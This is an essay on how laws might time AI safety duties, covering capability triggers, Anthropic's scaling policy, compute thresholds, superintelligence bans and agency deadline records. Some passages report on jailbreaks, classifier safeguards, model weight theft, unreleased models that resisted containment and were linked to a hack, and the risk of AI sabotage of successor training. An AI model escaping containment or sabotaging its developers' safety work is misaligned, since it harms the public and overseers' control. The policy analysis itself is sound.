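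Competition can lead companies to disclose what they can achieve. In the 1990s American carmakers criticized one of California's new emission limits as unrealistically expensive to meet. In January 1995 Honda announced that it could build a gasoline engine to meet the limit at a reasonable cost, and according to Miller and Solomon, other companies quickly suggested that they would soon have comparable technology. A Ford spokesperson said that probably all manufacturers had some vehicles that met the limit but had chosen not to announce it yet. An AI company with a good safety method might likewise want the law to require it, especially if rivals would find it costly to adopt. But Honda made its announcement under a technology-forcing program, when it could expect every carmaker to need such an engine. A company has less to gain from disclosing its method when no requirement is coming.

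Supporters of waiting can partly answer this objection by proposing to take the decision about readiness away from industry. Government could pay independent groups to develop tests, guarantee them access to models, and let an agency declare a standard ready over companies' objections. This would make stalling harder, but the agency would need much of the expertise whose absence was a reason to wait. A backstop date would limit what companies could gain by stalling, though legislators would have to choose it with the same limited knowledge of what is feasible.

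## The case for triggers instead of dates

Even a backstop date is a guess about the future, so people who favor triggers would keep dates out of the law as far as possible. A developer would have to adopt a particular safeguard once its model reached a particular level of ability, whether that happened next month or in 2040.

Supporters of triggers argue that the danger from a model depends on what it can do, and nobody knows in advance when models will gain a dangerous ability. Suppose a legislature in 2023 had expected AI to become useful to amateur weapon-makers in 2028 and had required safeguards from then on. By May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was no longer sure that its newest model lacked this ability, so the law might have come more than two years too late. If legislators had guessed 2024 instead, developers would have had to pay for safeguards before their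 models needed them. A trigger avoids both mistakes, provided somebody can tell when a model has gained the ability.

Triggers may also be easier to agree on than dates. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who doubt they will ever arrive. The first group expects triggers to bring safeguards quickly, while the second expects companies to do little more than run some tests.

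Companies also have less reason to stall under a trigger than under a rule that takes effect only once standards exist. To delay a duty under a trigger, a company has to limit its model's capability and lose customers, or persuade people that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

### An if-then commitment, step by step

Most proposed triggers for AI are if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain capability. The Carnegie Endowment works through an example about chemical and biological weapons.

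*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve advance preparation. One is the ability to coach a malicious person who has a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has this capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

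The ideal test would be to give such people the model and count how many succeed, but nobody could do that safely. Researchers can instead ask amateurs to do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 most tests were simpler, such as sets of questions about biology. Answering questions is much easier than coaching someone through the real task, so a model that does badly is probably not dangerous in this way, while a model that does well may or may not be. A cautious developer therefore treats a model as having crossed the line somewhat before it clearly has.

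Developers usually run the tests on their own models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also work on such tests, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks the approach will eventually need qualified outside auditors and the force of law.

The developer must then have two safeguards in place. First, users must be reliably unable to get the dangerous advice, even with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Second, the developer must protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove its restrictions. If the developer can't do both, it should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

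Triggers require someone to name the dangerous ability in advance, and they do little about harm that builds up from many small incidents.

### How it worked for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a commitment of this kind, which the company applied that May. The threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

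Anthropic had to test a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one tested that way. That meant either a gain as large as one from quadrupling the training computation, or six months' worth of refinements. Anthropic's researchers tested versions without the usual safety training, because an attacker might remove it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If the company couldn't show that it was, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

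Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but that a model in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards before determining whether the model required them. It added classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. It also had more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave its systems, because stealing the model would require copying an enormous file.

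Anthropic's safeguards were ready, so it did not need its fallback measures. If they had not been ready, it could have used a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If no substitute was good enough, it had promised to withdraw the model or, if it couldn't secure the weights, to delete them. It would also have paused training any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

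The trigger led to safeguards in time, and Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and it found the safeguards affordable. The episode doesn't show what a company would do if a safeguard were ruinously expensive or didn't exist.

A company that uses triggers still needs dates. It needs time to build safeguards, so it has to forecast when its models will need them. It also needs a testing schedule, because a model can cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late. The company then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one encouraged rushed work.

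### Computation as a stand-in for capability

Legislators have mostly based triggers on training computation rather than capability tests. A developer can calculate training computation before training begins, but it can't measure a model's abilities until it has at least partly trained the model.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2, 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if they are just as capable.

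California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen (2025).

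New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, as IRMI explains, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that developers must disclose information and report incidents, and that the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework. The amendments made the state's Department of Financial Services a regulator with broad powers to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

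The amendments to New York's RAISE Act also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test.

Neither American law specifies a safeguard that a model above the 10^26 threshold must have. In effect, a large developer that crosses the threshold must write its own if-then commitments, or something like them, and follow them. The European Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce risk, but it doesn't set a numerical target either.

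Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that computation is a poor proxy for many of the harms people care about, and that legislators should regulate uses instead. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, describes a hypothetical small model trained only on material about building a nuclear or biological weapon. Such a model could need less computation than OpenAI's GPT-3, whose training took an estimated 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or about 0.3 percent of the American threshold.

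SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computation threshold, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure. The clause would have helped cover efficient general-purpose models, though probably not the small weapons model.

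A compute threshold seems more useful for deciding who must run tests than for deciding which safeguards are due. It exempts nearly all developers with little effort, and the tests can then distinguish between the remaining models. But the threshold would need regular revision, since better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

### What companies did as the thresholds came closer

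In 2024 the three leading American developers all had policies under which they might pause. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's looser policy was to put a model on hold or take other precautions if it reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implicitly required a temporary pause in training if safety procedures fell behind.

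In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a smaller change in May, the month it first used its ASL-3 safeguards. It stopped requiring those safeguards to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that such theft contributed little to the risks in question.

The larger change came in 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a rewritten policy without that threshold. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy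 Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm | Anthropic promises to delay only under stated competitive conditions, though it may pause at other times |
| First threshold for automated AI research | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation |
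| What Anthropic must do at that threshold | Have ASL-3 security and show that it has reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level | Pursue security research, keep and analyze records of AI development, assess its models' behavior and publish reports with outside review |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |

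Anthropic described the older document as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the newer one, it says of its most ambitious safety measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety is as good as theirs. These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which seems the most likely case and the one where a promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

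Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if one careful company stops, the others carry on and the least careful set the pace. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for a single company to achieve. The research organization RAND has described the highest of its own security levels as not currently possible.

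The company had also found its thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, there are more powerful models.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, objected that employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people in 2020 had written triggers for a pause, today's models would already have set off most of them, and that companies across the industry should behave as if they had made those promises.

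Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more forgiving. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. They were unhappy about the change at first but came to think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding Anthropic's new risk reports, and that Anthropic will largely be assessing itself.

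Some revisions to a threshold correct a mistake rather than weaken a commitment. In 2024, Anthropic decided that it had set an early threshold for autonomous behavior too low, and turned it into a prompt for further testing. A legislature would want some way to make similar corrections. But if a company can rewrite a threshold as its model approaches it, the threshold is more a forecast of the company's behavior than a binding commitment.

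Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is stronger evidence against voluntary triggers than against legal ones. A law that bound every serious competitor would remove Anthropic's main reason for backing down, although no single country can bind them all. Such a law could still leave it unclear whether a threshold had been crossed. To address that, legislators could borrow the rule from Anthropic's older policy and treat a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise.

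Existing American laws let each company decide what its safety framework contains. California requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but doesn't forbid the change. Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with such laws, so rewriting its voluntary policy didn't automatically change its legal duties.

### Models that stay inside the company

A trigger can also be tied to the wrong event. If a duty begins when a company releases a model, the company can avoid the duty by using the model only internally.

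This problem has become urgent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. It reports that both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

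Keeping a model off the market protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but does much less about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Mills attributes some of the industry's most alarming safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage by AI to be greatest inside the major AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

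The laws cover internal models unevenly. The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before that. California's law covers companies before they release anything, because it applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. But the developer writes the summary itself, and the law doesn't require it to stop using a model it reports as dangerous.

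Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. Under the older version, Anthropic would have paused training if its security was inadequate, whether or not it planned to release the model. Under the newer one, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already reported on. The public will learn more about internal models, but Anthropic has promised less restraint in building them.

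Legislators could attach safeguards to an earlier event, such as the start of a very large training run or the first time a company lets a model do research on its own. Computation is a convenient measure because a company uses it whether or not it sells the model. The regulator would still have to know that the event had happened. It could monitor large data centers, send inspectors or rely on whistleblowers, who made the current dispute public.

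## The case for a ban until safety is shown

People who favor a ban would prohibit a class of AI system, such as superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task), until its makers had shown that it was safe. Under a trigger, by contrast, a company may keep building more capable models until an event starts a duty.

A ban until safety is shown reverses the usual burden of proof. In most industries a company can sell a product unless the government shows that it is dangerous, so the product stays on the market while the evidence is unclear. New drugs are an exception, because a company can't sell one in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it is for the most advanced AI.

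A ban also doesn't require legislators to forecast when the technology will be ready, because it lasts until someone invents a safe design, whether that takes two years or forty. When duties take effect only once standards exist, companies have a reason to stall the standards. Under a ban, they can't enter the market until someone works out how to prove safety, so they have to pay for the research.

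Supporters add that an unnecessary ban would do much less harm than an uncontrollable system, because the ban would withhold some benefits only while it lasted, whereas the system could do permanent damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world forgoes 5 percent of its annual output for each year without superintelligence, and that it would lose a hundred years of output in a catastrophe. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. The argument still assumes that catastrophe is a real possibility and that waiting makes it less likely. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

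### The Statement on Superintelligence and the bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports its development. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

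Because of the second condition, a company could prove its system safe and still not get permission to build it. People might reasonably object to a controllable machine that took their jobs or left them with no say in how society is run. The statement sets no date, and it doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree.

Two American bills introduced before the summer of 2026 have parts of this structure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before selling them. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of AI data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium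 on AI data centers* quotes the clause that keeps the moratorium in place until Congress passes another law expressly ending it. A developer could not end the moratorium by proving that its AI is safe.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent. A separate pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting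 work and get approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on September 8, 2026. More than 70 members of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government opposed the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that the nonprofit ControlAI drew up the bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law.

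ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat or get around the army, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who developed it, even recklessly, could be imprisoned for life. The draft also names four "precursor skills": breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary code would be a defense.

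Neither proposal would lift its ban on superintelligence once somebody proved a system safe, so a company that invented a safe system would have to persuade a legislature to change the law. Only the American bill's rules for other advanced AI resemble drug approval.

### Radical technology-forcing

In *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (1994), the law professor Thomas McGarity describes a regulator that bans or phases out a harmful product before a good replacement exists, in the hope that companies will invent one. The regulator must judge whether the present risk is acceptable and whether substitutes are likely to exist by the time the ban takes effect, but doesn't have to work out a safe dose or the best pollution control for each kind of factory.

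Mirex, a pesticide that kills fire ants, is McGarity's clearest example of success. The US Department of Agriculture sprayed it from bombers over hundreds of southern counties. It caused cancer in laboratory mice, and an EPA survey found it in the body fat of many people in the treated states. The only other registered product that worked was chlordane, which the EPA was also trying to restrict. Some officials feared that without mirex the ants would spread across the South and Midwest. Lawyers for the EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund replied that nobody would develop a substitute while the government gave mirex away. In 1976 the parties agreed to phase out mirex over two years.

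Four companies applied to register substitutes well within that time. The EPA approved one replacement, the bait Amdro, in 1980, so the ban took effect slightly before a good product was available. By the early 1990s landowners could choose among several insecticides and baits, as well as a slower biological treatment. Fire ants were still a nuisance, but McGarity reports that their range had not grown appreciably.

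Removing lead from gasoline took much longer. In the early 1970s about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead, and the EPA ordered refiners to cut it to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. The energy crisis delayed this until 1982. An exemption for small refiners then led companies to start mixing cheap imported fuel with leaded gasoline, and those companies lobbied to keep the exemption. The EPA considered repealing the whole rule, but a national study found that lead in people's blood had fallen along with the use of leaded gasoline. In 1985 the agency adopted a limit of 0.1 grams per gallon, effective the next year. By then, large refiners had retooled their plants to make almost only unleaded fuel.

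The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows why the burden of proof matters. In 1989 the agency ordered most commercial uses phased out over seven years. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court set the rule aside because the EPA had not shown that every less burdensome option would fail. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and the EPA banned chrysotile, the last form of asbestos in American commerce, in 2024.

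McGarity thinks the method suits problems that have a single cause and would be severe if nobody acted. It is risky when society can't do without the product. In the early 1970s, for example, Congress would not ban the internal combustion engine, because carmakers might have failed to find another engine in time.

### How the world phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the largest case of this kind. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, make foam and clean circuit boards, and they were cheap, stable and nearly nontoxic. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

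The first schedule required only a 50 percent cut. Governments tightened it twice in five years as the evidence showed more damage and substitutes appeared. The table gives the limits on the main CFCs in industrialized countries, relative to 1986.

| Agreement | Schedule |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20 percent cut in 1993, 50 percent cut in 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 percent cut in 1995, 85 percent cut in 1997, complete phase-out in 2000 |
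| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 percent cut in 1994, complete phase-out in 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them switch. McGarity warns that a regulator can extend a phase-out more easily than shorten it, but the protocol's members could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, without ratification by every country. They could also exempt essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, which kept an exemption for years while companies tested new propellants on patients.

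In 1987, CFC substitutes were ready for some uses but not others. Spray cans could already use other gases, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, chemists knew of a promising compound, HFC-134a, but nobody made it on a commercial scale and its toxicity tests were incomplete. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had searched for alternatives in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when regulation looked less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. The treaty created that market. Companies pooled their toxicity testing, and carmakers were switching to HFC-134a by the early 1990s. Many electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them without needing to clean them.

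Countries have now eliminated about 99 percent of the production and use of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The HFCs that replaced these substances don't harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

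The CFC phase-out is evidence that a ban can speed up invention. It is weaker evidence for an open-ended ban, because governments set dates for the phase-out and had a rough idea of how long the substitutes would take to develop.

### Is there a substitute for superintelligence?

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas cooled it. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute supports a ban on superintelligence and argues in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI tools can help solve the world's most pressing problems without it. Casar also expects AI to produce medical breakthroughs and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

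Opponents doubt that lesser tools could do the same job. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice faster medical and scientific progress, higher productivity and lower costs for families. The dispute is partly about whether the danger can be separated from the usefulness. HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, cools a car without the chlorine that destroys ozone. But a system that could run a research program better than any human team might be dangerous because of the same ability to plan and act that made it useful. In that case there may never be a safe substitute, and the ban would last indefinitely. Supporters might accept that, but they could not cite the mirex and CFC cases as a reason to expect a replacement.

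The current bills also weaken the incentive to look for a way to make the banned AI safe. DuPont could sell its substitute as soon as it worked, while an AI company that succeeded under a permanent ban could only hope for repeal. The research might also be illegal, since under ControlAI's draft even research with beneficial aims can be an offense. A law meant to force invention would need to set conditions for lifting the ban and license the experiments that could help meet them.

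### Enforcement, rivals and proof

A ban has to cover work inside companies, so inspectors need a way to find that work. ControlAI's draft would require major suppliers of AI computing power to record who uses it, and would let inspectors test a company's models without the company watching. Violations would still be harder to detect than with CFCs, because training a model releases no gas that distant stations can measure, although it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. In 2018, scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

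The ban's wording is another difficulty. The American bill would prohibit any system with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can do this, so the bill would apparently outlaw products already in use. Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly builds better AI, but it would still need to define that process.

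The most common objection to a ban is that a rival state could build superintelligence first. President Donald Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Roll Call reports that some people in the tech industry oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. Sobel answers in PoliticsHome that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If that is right, a country gains nothing by building it first. But this argument only helps if rival governments believe it, because a government that thinks it can control the system has a strong reason to continue.

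The other reply is a treaty, and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised an international moratorium in the House of Lords in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). ControlAI's draft would oblige the British government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. The Montreal Protocol had such a measure, under which its members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. This made staying out expensive, and every UN member eventually joined. Export controls on AI chips might work similarly. But CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and some of the companies that made them expected to profit from the replacements.

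The last objection is that nobody has defined what proof of safety would be enough to lift the ban. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 60 percent of experts or 95 percent, and the experts might disagree about how small a risk is small enough. Supporters can reply that drug law is also vague, and that regulators gave "safe" a practical meaning over decades of trials. But drug companies can begin with a few dozen volunteers, which limits how many people a mistake can harm. Without a similarly limited trial for superintelligence, a regulator would have to decide from indirect evidence or keep the ban in place.

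## How often legislated dates are kept

Whichever of these approaches a legislature chose, it would need a public body to write rules, approve tests or decide on applications, and would probably set that body a deadline. American agencies have missed more than half of their statutory deadlines in each of the main counts. They have met deadlines set by judges much more often.

| Dates counted | Number | Met on time |
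|---|---|---|
| Statutory dates for all federal agencies, 1995–2014 | 2,684 | 47% |
| Court-ordered dates in the same years | Just under 600 | Nearly 80% |
| Toxic-waste law of 1986, dates up to September 1988 | 62 | 44% |
| Three parts of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, dates up to April 2005 | 338 | 11% |
| Clean Air Act rules on factories, power plants and other fixed sources | More than 1,000 | 16% |

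The first two rows come from Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published in 2015. Atherley searched the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned rules, and found more than 4,320 statutory deadlines, of which 2,684 had usable information on compliance. Agencies met 46.0 percent of the deadlines in which Congress had ordered a particular action, and 50.6 percent of the others, such as periodic reviews.

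These figures probably overstate how often agencies met their deadlines. The agencies reported the dates themselves, and if an entry gave only a month, Atherley assumed that the agency had acted on the 1st and that the deadline was the 15th. The on-time rate varied a lot from year to year. It was above 70 percent in 2000 and below 35 percent in 2011, when many deadlines from the Dodd-Frank Act and the Affordable Care Act fell due.

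The record is much worse for the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) covers 338 duties whose deadlines had passed. The EPA completed 37 on time and 256 late, 94 of them by more than two years, and had not completed the other 45. It therefore missed 89 percent of the deadlines. Wu puts the share at 76 percent, but that doesn't count the 45 unfinished duties as missed. A passage in the report's summary can also mislead readers because it treats all 338 duties as completed, which would leave 82 on time.

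The EPA did best on acid rain, where its rules mostly concerned one industry and it met 8 of 26 deadlines. For hazardous air pollutants, it had to write standards for 174 categories of polluters and met only 13 of 229 deadlines.

Oddly, Atherley found that the EPA met 64.5 percent of its deadlines, the highest rate among the ten agencies with the most deadlines. But the count covers all of the EPA's laws and starts in 1995, after some of the deadlines in the 1990 amendments had passed. It also relies on a list of rules that agencies are working on, so it might omit duties that the EPA had quietly dropped.

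GAO's *Superfund* (1988) shows how much meeting a deadline depends on the task. Of the 62 deadlines that had passed under the toxic-waste law, those responsible missed 35, five of them by ten days or less and three by more than a year. GAO also forecast results for another 25 deadlines. When these forecasts are added to the past results, the Treasury would meet 9 of its 10 deadlines and the EPA 17 of its 40, but most of the Treasury's duties under the law were quarterly estimates of tax revenue.

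Businesses met none of their six deadlines, but GAO counted a deadline as met only if everyone subject to it had complied. Many individual businesses reported their chemicals on time, although in some states well under half did. By the same measure, a deadline for ten AI companies would count as missed if even one of them was late.

The figure of 16 percent comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA’s Dereliction of Duty*, which found that the EPA had missed 84 percent of its deadlines by an average of 4.3 years. The institute opposes much federal regulation, and it uses the figure to argue that the EPA neglects its duties to work on climate change. An earlier study, which the institute announced in *EPA’s Shocking Record of Failure on Statutory Deadlines Raises Serious Questions* (2013), found 196 of 200 rules late. The results depend considerably on the sample. The later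 study added the EPA's reviews of state clean-air plans, which were late by 1.9 years on average, while standards for whole industries were late by 7.8 years.

The institute's politics matter more for its explanation of the missed deadlines than for its figure. GAO found an even lower share on time, and Public Citizen, a liberal advocacy group that Atherley cites, found that agencies had missed 78 percent of the deadlines for 159 rules in 2011. The institute blames the EPA's priorities, while EPA officials told GAO that the delays came from too many new duties at once, long consultations and lawsuits over earlier rules. Both explanations could be partly right.

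### What the counts cannot show

These studies mostly count rules, reports and reviews by public bodies. They don't measure how often a technology arrived by the date set in law. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for technology deadlines, so the evidence comes from individual cases, such as car emissions and airbags. The 47 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI companies would meet a safety standard on time.

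A late rule doesn't always leave the public unprotected. The EPA's 45 unfinished duties included 15 rules on fumes from products such as cleaning fluids and insecticides. Officials told GAO that many states' own rules were achieving what a national rule would have. Conversely, a bad rule issued on time would count as a success.

The counts also can't show what would have happened without a deadline. The EPA eventually completed 111 of the 114 clean-air duties that had no date (97 percent), but only 87 percent of those that had one. The two groups contained different kinds of work, so the difference doesn't prove that deadlines are useless. GAO thought the deadlines had helped by giving structure to the EPA's efforts.

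The figures are most relevant to AI law where a company's duty depends on an agency's work. Suppose a company can't comply until one agency has defined a test and another has approved the laboratories that run it. If each agency has a 47 percent chance of being on time and the delays are unrelated, the chance that both are on time is only 22 percent. The real chance would probably be higher, because the same causes would often delay both, but it couldn't be more than 47 percent.

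The EPA had similar trouble with toxic waste sites. It had to inspect thousands of them by January 1989 and decide by a later deadline which ones qualified for cleanup. It couldn't finish the inspections in time, so it expected to miss the second deadline too.

### Speed and its costs

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* provides the best-known estimate of how deadlines affect agencies' speed. Wu reports that, in that study, rules with deadlines took about 100 days less on average than rules without them, though the effect was modest for many agencies. Agencies still finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant rules.

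Other researchers have found less benefit. Groseclose (1994), in *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, compared the publication dates that the EPA projected for its clean-air rules with what happened between 1989 and 1992. The EPA missed 86 percent of its projected dates for proposed rules, and rules with statutory deadlines missed their dates about as often as the rest. This can be consistent with the 100-day estimate, because a rule can miss an optimistic date and still appear sooner than it would have without the deadline. Atherley cites another study that argues deadlines worsen delays by encouraging agencies to choose unrealistic target dates.

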